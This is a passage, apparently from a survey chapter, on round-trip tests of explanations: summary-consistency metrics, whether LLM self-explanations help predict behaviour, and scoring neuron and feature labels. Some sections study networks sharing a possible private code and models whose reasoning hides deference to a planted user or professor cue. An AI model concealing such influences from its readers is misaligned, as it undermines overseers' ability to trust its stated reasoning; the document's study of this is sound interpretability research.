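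The explanations stay in ordinary English mainly because the first network also learns to imitate reference explanations made from 48 templates. It also has a mechanism for copying the names of steps directly from the certificate. When Rodriguez and colleagues removed the imitation and relied on the cycle and a fluency score, the first network's output drifted until the second could no longer read it, and the system collapsed within one or two passes through the data. This suggests that the cycle doesn't enforce soundness by itself.

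To test whether the two networks shared a private code, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the first network's explanations before the second network read them. With one fixed setting for generating text, 61.7% of the unaltered explanations led to certificates with no wrong facts. This fell to 17.1% when two names were swapped, 6.2% when the words were shuffled, and zero when the content was replaced with random words. They conclude that the networks have no private code, but a code made of words would also break under these changes. Their best evidence is that the second network rebuilt 96.4% of the certificates without a wrong fact when it read reference explanations, which the first network had not written. The second network can therefore interpret the templates in their ordinary sense, and the first network's explanations closely resemble those templates. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge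 that they can't completely exclude some adaptation between the two networks.

Their main result is that 90.0% of 420 test certificates were rebuilt with no wrong facts, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of large language models. They raised the figure from 61.7% to 90.0% by using 37 different settings for generating the text. For some types of certificate they chose the best setting in advance, and for the others they tried all 37 and kept the explanation whose rebuilt certificate recovered the most original facts. The second network therefore helped to select the explanations as well as grade them, which favours any incorrect explanation from which it happens to rebuild the right facts. Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound on faithfulness because the second network sometimes fails on correct explanations, but it would be a lower bound only if the network never passed an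 incorrect one.

The language models in the comparison had no such selection, and the comparison program could penalize them harshly. In one case, a model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" with a capital P, and the program counted this as an invented step, though a human auditor would hardly have noticed the capital.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested four language models in all 16 pairings of writer and reader. Models rebuilt the certificate without a wrong fact 73.7% of the time on average when reading their own explanations in a separate session, and 69.7% of the time when reading another model's. Each model appears equally often as writer and as reader in both averages, so differences in general ability can't explain the gap. The models never trained together for the task, but each seems to understand its own habits of expression better than other models do. A model that grades its own explanations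 therefore has a small advantage, even without a deliberate code.

### Summaries

Rodriguez and colleagues say their method doesn't extend to summaries, which have no fixed set of facts to compare. A good summary also leaves things out on purpose, so the full document can't be rebuilt from it. Researchers have instead tested smaller pieces of the document, by asking questions or predicting words.

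*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS. A model writes questions about names and other phrases in the summary. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the document, and the score measures how well the answers match. FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) takes a phrase out of a summary sentence, turns the rest into a question, and checks whether a model can find the missing phrase in the document. Both methods test only whether the document supports what the summary states, because their questions come from the summary. QuestEval (Scialom and colleagues, 2021) adds questions that come from the document and checks whether the summary answers them, which tests how much of the document's content the summary keeps.

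Prediction checks are closer to a true round trip. BLANC, from *Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon, 2020), hides words in the document and has a model guess them. Its score is the improvement in the model's accuracy when it sees the summary instead of meaningless filler. The Shannon score, from *Play the Shannon Game with Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021), uses the probability that a language model gives to the document's words:

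[log p(D|S) − log p(D)] / [log p(D|D) − log p(D)]

Here p(D) is the probability the model assigns to the document without help, p(D|S) is the probability after it has read the summary, and p(D|D) is the probability after it has read the document itself. A score of 0 means the summary didn't help, and 1 means it helped as much as the whole document. The numerator is the same kind of quantity as the lower bound on mutual information that Barber and Agakov derived, applied to a single document.

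An invented document shows how these checks treat different faults:

> The council voted on Monday to close the old pier. Ana Ruiz, an engineer, had found rust in its supports. Ben Cole, who runs the café there, opposed the closure.

Consider three summaries of it:

- **Omission:** "The council voted to close the old pier."
- **Invented fact:** "The council voted to close the old pier after Ana Ruiz found rust in its supports. Repairs will cost two million dollars."
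- **Swapped name:** "The council voted to close the old pier after Ben Cole found rust in its supports."

Suppose the document yields four questions, whose answers are the pier, Ana Ruiz, the rust and Ben Cole. Each summary yields one question for each of these items it mentions, and the invented cost yields one more. The prediction check hides the six words "pier", "Ana", "Ruiz", "rust", "Ben" and "Cole", and we assume the reader can fill them in only with words from the summary. If the summary names only one person, the reader uses that name in both places.

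| Summary | Questions from the summary that match | Questions from the document that match | Hidden words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Invented fact | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Swapped name | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

Questions drawn from the summary expose both falsehoods, because the document gives no cost for repairs and names Ana Ruiz as the person who found the rust. The first summary, which is true but says little, gets full marks on these questions. The prediction check reverses this order, and both false summaries score four times as high as the true one. The sentence about two million dollars doesn't lower the score, because the reader can still restore the other words. The swapped name is wrong in one place but happens to be right in the other.

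QuestEval combines the scores from its two sets of questions with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. If we ignore the extra weight it gives to more important questions, the results here would be 0.40 for the omission, 0.75 for the invented fact and 0.57 for the swapped name. The summary with the omission again scores lowest, although it is the only true one. False statements are easier to catch by looking at the score for the summary's questions alone, before it is averaged with coverage.

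In a real system, a model asked "What did Ben Cole find?" may overlook the wrong name, answer "rust" from the document, and so miss the error. The Shannon score might also penalize the swap more than a count of restored words does, because a reader who confidently expects "Ben Cole" will give "Ana Ruiz" a very low probability.

These methods used small models trained to write questions, answer them or fill in words. A large language model can now compare a summary with its document in one step, but that isn't always reliable either. Laban and colleagues tried general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, on their edited documents, and none accounted for more than 25% of the variation in their specialised scores. Newer work on activations still uses questions, as in the test by Lek and colleagues where a model has to say whether Alice or Bob lent the book.

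### Solutions to problems

A solution usually repeats some of its question, though it doesn't have to preserve it. Kim and Yoon's CCQA uses this repetition to regenerate the question from each solution when a small model's five answers have no majority. The model that regenerates the question was trained on standard sets of questions and answers, so it couldn't have learned a private code shared with the model that wrote the solution.

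Kim and Yoon tested eight models on six sets of maths and commonsense questions. Their method was more accurate than majority voting alone in 36 of the 48 combinations, equally accurate in seven and less accurate in five. The average gain was 0.9 percentage points. The largest was on a set of arithmetic problems, where one model's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 98.9%.

The effect is easier to see on questions without a majority answer. These made up 36% of a set of school maths problems. Voting chose the right answer for 19% of them, and regenerating the question did so for 22%. All five solutions to some of these problems may have been wrong, so no method of choosing could have succeeded. On yes-or-no questions without a majority, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. Five yes-or-no answers always contain a majority, so the model must sometimes have given neither answer, and part of the gain may come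 from avoiding these unusable responses.

A worked example in the paper suggests why the gains are modest. Marco and his dad have picked 30 pounds of strawberries, and his dad's weigh 11 pounds. The solution subtracts 11 from 30 to get 19, and the second model correctly regenerates the question of how much Marco's strawberries weigh. A solution that mistakenly got 18 would still mention the same people and weights, so it would lead back to the same question and could earn the same score. Regenerating the question can expose a solution that misread the problem or used the wrong numbers, but it will often miss an error in the calculation.

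## Predicting a model's behaviour from its own explanation

When a language model explains its own answer, a round-trip check measures how well the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. Researchers call this reader a predictor or a simulator.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim set out two forms of the test in 2017. In forward simulation, the early version already described, the predictor uses the input and the explanation to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts what the model would do with a changed input.

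*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tried both forms of the test on people, using five methods for explaining text and tabular classifiers. The explanations clearly helped people predict the model's behaviour in very few cases. LIME, which approximates a model near a given input with a simpler model, helped with tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

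Recent studies of language models mostly use the counterfactual form. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, follow this procedure:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The predictor sees the question, the answer and a changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed question.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
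4. The model answers the changed question, and the researchers score both guesses.

The gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

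The invented model from earlier calls any film review with an exclamation mark positive and judges the rest by their words. It has labelled "The plot drags, but the lead actor is superb!" positive. A false explanation cites the praise for the actor, and a true one cites the exclamation mark. Without an explanation, the predictor repeats the model's first answer.

| Changed review | Model's answer | Guess without explanation | Guess with "praise for the actor" | Guess with "the exclamation mark" |
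|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot drags, and the lead actor is dreadful." | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| "The plot races, and the lead actor is superb!" | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| "The plot drags, and the lead actor is dreadful!" | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| "The lead actor is wooden." | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The predictor is right 50% of the time without an explanation, 75% with the false one and 100% with the true one. The normalised gain is therefore 0.5 for the false explanation and 1 for the true one. The false explanation gives half the possible gain because praise and exclamation marks mostly occur together in these reviews. Without the third review, its normalised gain would also be 1.

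A stronger predictor might judge the reviews by their words from the start. It would be right 75% of the time without help, and the false explanation would add nothing. So the same explanation can look useful or useless depending on the predictor and the changed inputs.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation, an explanation can succeed by stating the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this label leakage. One of its questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" points to the option "exhaustion" even if the predictor hasn't seen the question. Leakage is also very common in human explanations. In two standard collections of these, a predictor could recover the answer from the explanation alone about 85%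 and 97% of the time.

Hase and colleagues adjust for this by having the predictor guess from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if it is enough by itself. They then calculate the gain from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two groups equal weight:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

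Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is 10. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often implies the answer. Leaking explanations can still raise the adjusted score, but they don't get extra weight for being more numerous.

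Counterfactual simulation makes leakage less of a problem, because the answer to the original question may be wrong for the changed one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly as well. Chen and colleagues had language models write changed questions to suit each explanation, and people decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. They discarded the questions for which it implied none and calculated two measures from the rest:

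precision = share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

"All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly" because it implies answers to more varied questions. It is also less precise if the model knows that penguins can't fly.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Chains of thought, which a model writes before its answer, were not much more precise than post-hoc explanations, which it writes afterwards. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then wrote that pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations.

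Chen and colleagues checked that their test could detect bad explanations by having a model generate explanations for the answer it had not given. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But they didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80% could come from the explanations, the readers' own knowledge or both.

### Evidence that explanations help

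Mayne and colleagues included this missing comparison. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets. In most of the data sets, the model reads a short description of a person and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. The changed question in each pair came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two details. Five language models served as predictors.

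On average, every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, or 36% of the possible improvement.

The averages hide some serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures on principle. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. On dilemmas like this, the normalised gain averaged only 6%, and six models' explanations made predictions significantly worse.

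Some errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for this reason that a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues repeatedly sampled two models' answers and calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. Its normalised gain would have been 78% for one model and 91% for the other, but the actual gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

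The study also tested whether a model's own explanations were better than another model's, by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

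Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged information, which is information about a model's workings that an outside observer can't get from its inputs and outputs. Their figures also imply that the substitutes delivered 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from something any capable model could supply after seeing the question and the answer.

Part of that benefit may come from correcting the predictors' habits. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. An explanation can have this effect by drawing attention to details that matter for the task, whether or not they affected this model's answer.

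In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) examined how the choice of changed questions affects the result. They altered yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge in ways drawn from the study of conversation, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key word for a near-synonym, or adding a relevant fact. They compared these with changed questions that language models had written freely.

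Explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The weaker predictor gained most on questions with a substituted word, while the stronger one's largest gains included questions with changes such as "all" to "some". The stronger predictor had little room to improve on questions with added facts, because it already scored 63% on them without an explanation. The weaker one scored 41%, which is below chance for yes-or-no questions. The predictors could apparently decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from answering more often.

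Hong and Roth also ran a study with people, using 50 questions with seven changed versions of each. Participants saw a "robot's" answer to the original question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer, not give their own. The explanations improved their accuracy too, and their written comments suggested that they had used the explanations to predict better.

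A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compares models' own explanations with feature attributions, which measure how much each part of the input affects the output. Hong and Roth turned the attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted the answer to the second question in each pair. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

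| Explanation of the first answer | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence or word, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording did little to improve prediction, and single words lacked the context to be useful. The advantage of chains of thought is harder to interpret. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning behind the first answer had already noted that the passage didn't mention such an office, so it nearly stated the second answer. One model's reasoning also helped when Hong and Roth used it to predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved prediction by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the others,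 so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

Chains of thought don't have an advantage in every setting. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, they did no better than post-hoc explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' tests of the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the private reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

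A model's ordinary reasons may be least helpful when it does something odd. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour. When it finds an example, a language model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function that takes two numbers, "max" and "min", and returns a random one. The model misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The original names had suggested an upper and a lower limit, although the function didn't use them that way.

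These experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor reads the model's response and a proposed edit, then predicts whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. The "no" cases are difficult because the investigating model had selected those edits as promising.

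Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their odd behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictor models, ranging from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not improve the predictions of the Qwen models' behaviour. In a similar test, descriptions of activations did not help either.

### Training models to give predictive explanations

If the gain measures something valuable, it may be worth training a model to increase it. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using two kinds of changed input. In the first, they planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The predictor read the model's reasoning and guessed what the model would answer without the cue. If the predictor guessed wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to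 be open about the cue, and training favoured the versions that led to correct predictions.

In one example, the question was whether eating a husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable, and the user suggested that the answer was no. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the suggestion. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, said that it would adjust its answer to the user's view, and answered no. Training discouraged the model from hiding its deference to the user, but didn't discourage the deference itself.

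Hase and Potts measured how often the predictor detected that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it correctly judged that a cue had not. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers it detected rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could expose every influenced answer by attributing all its answers to the cue.

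The other kind of change was more general, such as asking the same question about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". These changes showed an improvement of about 2 points, compared with 35 points on the combined measure for planted cues. On two of four data sets, a predictor that saw only the model's original answer improved as well, so the improvement there came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations.

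Skills learned from one kind of change didn't transfer to the other. Similarly, training on cues that favour an answer raised the combined measure from 34% to 72% for those cues, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that count against an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their two Qwen models on a much wider range of behaviour, using the investigators' reports as examples of good explanations. The resulting explanations made weak predictors more accurate and strong ones less accurate. They contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong predictors could already judge well from the model's response, so they had more accuracy to lose by believing the claims than weak predictors did.

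The smaller Qwen model also learned to attribute its answers to planted opinions almost indiscriminately. Its explanations cited the user's opinion 84% of the time when that opinion had changed the answer and 82% of the time when it had not. The larger model learned to distinguish the two cases somewhat better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. To test whether models have privileged information about themselves, Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations on a different task, so the two results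 don't conflict, but the newer one suggests that such an advantage is not easy to reproduce.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A predictor can also do well by solving the task itself. When asked how a model will classify a film review, it may classify the review and assume the model will agree. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models explanations of text classifiers and asked them to predict the classifiers' labels for new texts. They found strong signs that the language models were classifying the texts themselves.

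The new texts were chosen so that the classifier had labelled half of them incorrectly. A predictor that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Predictors given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored more than 70% on several data sets. A score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors, and the predictors probably did so because they misread the same texts as the classifier.

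Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions. On one set of film reviews, a predictor's answers matched the correct labels almost perfectly whatever explanation it received. Poché and colleagues also compared two explanations of how a classifier recognised dentists' biographies. One listed words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and the other listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Predictors scored the same with either of the methods that produced these explanations. Explanations mattered more for a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors did worse without help.

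These results suggest that the predictors relied mainly on their own knowledge, but they don't prove that the predictors didn't use the explanations. The explanations may have added little to that knowledge. Telling a predictor to imitate the classifier generally made its scores worse.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents the predictor from choosing the right one from general knowledge, but an explanation can then succeed by revealing which class each label stands for. This is a form of label leakage. Poché and colleagues deliberately built an explanation that linked "Class_0" to "surgeon" but contained nothing about how the classifier worked, and it beat every real method.

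Several controls can help, and each deals with a different weakness:

- A comparison without the explanation measures what the predictor already knows. Raw accuracy, such as the 80% precision that Chen and colleagues report, doesn't separate this from the effect of the explanation.
- Inputs that the model gets wrong, or on which the predictor and the model disagree, make it harder to succeed by solving the task. Hase and Potts selected their general changes in this way.
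- An empty explanation that merely names the answer shows how much leakage alone can earn.
- Explanations from another model reveal how much of the gain depends on the model's own account.
- Several different predictors reduce the risk that the result reflects one predictor's habits. In Poché and colleagues' tests, three language models gained slightly from explanations, but a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse.

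Bypassing inflates raw accuracy, but it can make the gain from an explanation look too small, because a predictor that ignores a good explanation doesn't benefit from it. Bypassing can't explain all of Karvonen and colleagues' results, though, because their strong predictors did worse with the trained explanations and so must have been using them.

### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory when they are compared by the strength of the predictor.

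| Explanations tested | Changed inputs | Weaker predictors | Stronger predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Records with one or two different details | Gain of 11 to 12 points | Gain of about 5 points |
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | Altered questions | Gain of about 30 points | Gain of about 15 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues, before training | Edits to prompts that caused odd behaviour | No gain | No gain |
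| Karvonen and colleagues, after training | Edits to prompts that caused odd behaviour | Gain | Loss |

Where explanations helped, they helped weaker predictors more. This is partly because a strong predictor has less room to improve, but the difference remains when each gain is measured as a share of the possible gain. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Qwen3 32B went from 65.0% to 76.9%, which is 34% of the possible gain, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 79.4% to 84.2%, which is 23%. Perhaps explanations mostly supply general knowledge about the task, which a stronger predictor already has.

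The changed inputs also differ greatly. A patient's record is a short list of details, so an explanation can easily mention the few that matter. When Mayne and colleagues allowed more details to change, the gain shrank. Distant questions bring other difficulties. Someone who knows that a model compares objects by weight still has to guess the weight it assigns to a dollar bill. In Karvonen and colleagues' prompts, the cause might be a single phrase or the name of a variable, and an explanation that missed it would not help.

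Karvonen and colleagues had also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. This favours cases where the usual reasons fail, whereas a random patient's record probably favours cases where they work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference in tasks may explain the disagreement with Mayne and colleagues. Neither result shows how often models explain themselves correctly in general.

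### From prediction to cause

A gain shows that an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour on the inputs tried, but not that the model used the stated reason. In the film-review example, praise for the actor helps because it tends to occur with the exclamation mark.

The most useful explanation may not be the most faithful one. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compares explanations for several purposes. Faithful explanations were best for checking whether a model used information it shouldn't. Robust explanations, which change little when the input changes slightly, were best for counterfactual simulation. A simple explanation that holds across nearby inputs can be easier to apply than an exact explanation of a single input.

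Researchers can test a stated reason more directly by editing something and running the model again. With a chain of thought, they can edit the reasoning itself, such as a number halfway through a calculation, and let the model continue from there. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using the written reasoning. If it doesn't, the reasoning may have been irrelevant, or the model may have corrected the error.

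A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even if altering it changes the answer. Suppose a planted cue gives a professor's answer, and this leads the model to write an argument for that answer. Altering the argument may well change the model's final answer, because the model follows what it has written. But the argument doesn't mention the professor's view, which led the model to write it.

Editing a post-hoc explanation is less informative, because the model had already answered when it wrote the explanation. Feeding the edited text back only tests how the model responds to a new input. Parcalabescu and Frank identified this weakness in tests that compare only a model's texts. Editing the original input makes more sense. If the film-review model's explanation attributes the answer to praise for the actor, one can change "superb" to "dreadful" and keep the exclamation mark. The answer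 would stay positive, which contradicts the explanation.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applies checks of this kind to three types of explanation: edited inputs that should change the answer, lists of important words, and versions of the input with the important words removed. The results depended heavily on the model and the data set, so success on one task is weak evidence that explanations on another can be trusted. Explanations in ordinary prose are harder to check because readers often can't tell from them exactly what would change the answer.

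Editing the input can show that part of it affected the output, but not how the model processed it. Two models might both respond to an exclamation mark, one by detecting the mark itself and the other by estimating how excited the writer sounds. Telling them apart would require inputs on which their outputs differ, or an intervention on their internal states.

The choice of edit is still crucial for this more limited purpose. Karvonen and colleagues gave a reasoning model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It chose "Phineas and Ferb" in all 30 responses and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times in 30. The show's fame could not explain the drop, since it had not changed. Only an edit that changed the order of the list could have revealed that position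 was important.

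## Predicting neuron and feature activity from a label

A round-trip check can also apply to one small part of a model, such as a neuron. A neuron is a single unit of the network that produces a number, its activity, for every token the model reads. As with the features described earlier, a reader uses a short label, such as "legal text", to predict where the neuron will be active, or "fire".

### Explain, simulate and score

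Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model. Both models are now old, but later methods keep the same basic design. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. GPT-2 XL reads 50,000 texts, and the researchers record the neuron's activity on each token.
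2. GPT-4 sees the 20 texts with the strongest activity and writes a label.
3. GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, sees only the label and other texts, and predicts the activity on each token.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted activity, p, and the actual activity, a.

score = average of (a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / (σₐ σₚ)

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the numbers vary. The score depends only on the pattern, so a simulator that always predicted half the true activity would still score 1.

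Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of texts that strongly activate the neuron and random texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mix contained five of each.

OpenAI's public summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and it rose to 0.718 when Bills and colleagues searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain. This suggested that the low scores were partly due to labeling single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Later work mostly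 uses sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate these things.

GPT-4 both wrote the labels and used them to predict activity, so a label might have scored well because of a meaning that only GPT-4 could recognize. Bills and colleagues checked for this with human judges, who also preferred the higher-scoring labels.

They had a second score in mind as well. It replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulated activity while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift:

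ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activity / shift with average activity)

A wrong prediction lowers this score only slightly where the output hardly depends on the neuron. The score takes a lot of compute to calculate, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Neither score requires the label to describe the neuron's role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activity equally well in both cases.

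### Cheaper tests and the errors they expose

Features from sparse autoencoders are inactive on nearly all text, so simulating one mostly means predicting zeros. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore uses a label to predict only whether the feature fires. In detection, the reader sees whole passages and picks those in which it expects the feature to fire somewhere. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the reader judges whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a Llama model costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

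Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, add tests that work differently. In one, a language model writes new passages to fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activity on these with its activity on ordinary text:

clarity = |2 × P(activity on new passage > activity on ordinary passage) − 1|

Clarity is 0 if the new passages produce the stronger activity half the time, and 1 if they always do. To measure purity, a model rates how well real passages fit the label. The score falls if unrelated passages also activate the feature strongly.

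Puri and colleagues also steer the model, which means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model writes. They count how often the text then contains the concept in the label:

steering score = (highest share − share with feature off) / (1 − share with feature off)

If 10% of texts contain the concept when the feature is off and 55% do at the most effective setting, the score is 0.5. Puri and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures only the feature's effect on the output.

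| Test | Error it exposes | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong tokens or strengths in the texts tried | Too broad a label, if the silent texts are unrelated to it |
| Detection | Wrong kind of passage | Wrong token in the right kind of passage |
| Fuzzing | Wrong token | Wrong context for the right token |
| Generation (clarity) | Too broad a label | Too narrow a label |
| Purity | A second meaning that the label omits | Wrong account of the feature's effect |
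| Steering | Wrong account of the feature's effect | Wrong account of what makes the feature fire |

One feature in Puri and colleagues' study fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Most passages written from that label failed to activate the feature. The label still did well on purity, because the real passages that activated the feature contained the word.

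Because the tests expose different errors, a label can do well on one and badly on another. Puri and colleagues found that, among labels for features of a Llama model, the 10% with the best simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity, and worse on purity. Human ratings don't show which test is best. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares the scores of 81 labels with human ratings and reports rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

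### A label that is too broad

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and those 100 are all uses of "court" in legal text. The label "legal text" fits 1,000 tokens, including those 100. Its recall, the share of firing tokens that fit the label, is 100%. Its precision, the share of fitting tokens on which the feature fires, is 10%, so a reader who uses the label to predict firing will be wrong on 900 of the 1,000 tokens.

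Suppose a reader uses the label to predict activity on 50 firing tokens and 50 silent ones, chosen at random. The reader gets all the firing tokens right. Of the 9,900 silent tokens, 900 fit the label, so the reader will wrongly expect four or five of the 50 silent tokens in the sample to fire. The accuracy is about 95%.

The table adds a label that is too narrow and fits only half of the tokens on which the feature fires. The table treats the feature as either on or off.

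| Label | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, balanced test | Correlation, balanced test | Correlation, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Court" in legal text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Legal text | 10% | 100% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| "Court" in criminal cases | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The balanced test ranks the broad label far above the narrow one, but the correlation over all tokens reverses the order. Top-and-random scoring has a similar bias because its samples also contain far more activity than ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when calculated only on random texts, although the learned features still beat the alternatives.

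A balanced test can still reveal the problem if researchers report its two kinds of error separately. Let r be the recall, f the share of silent tokens that fit the label, and b the share of all tokens on which the feature fires. Then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

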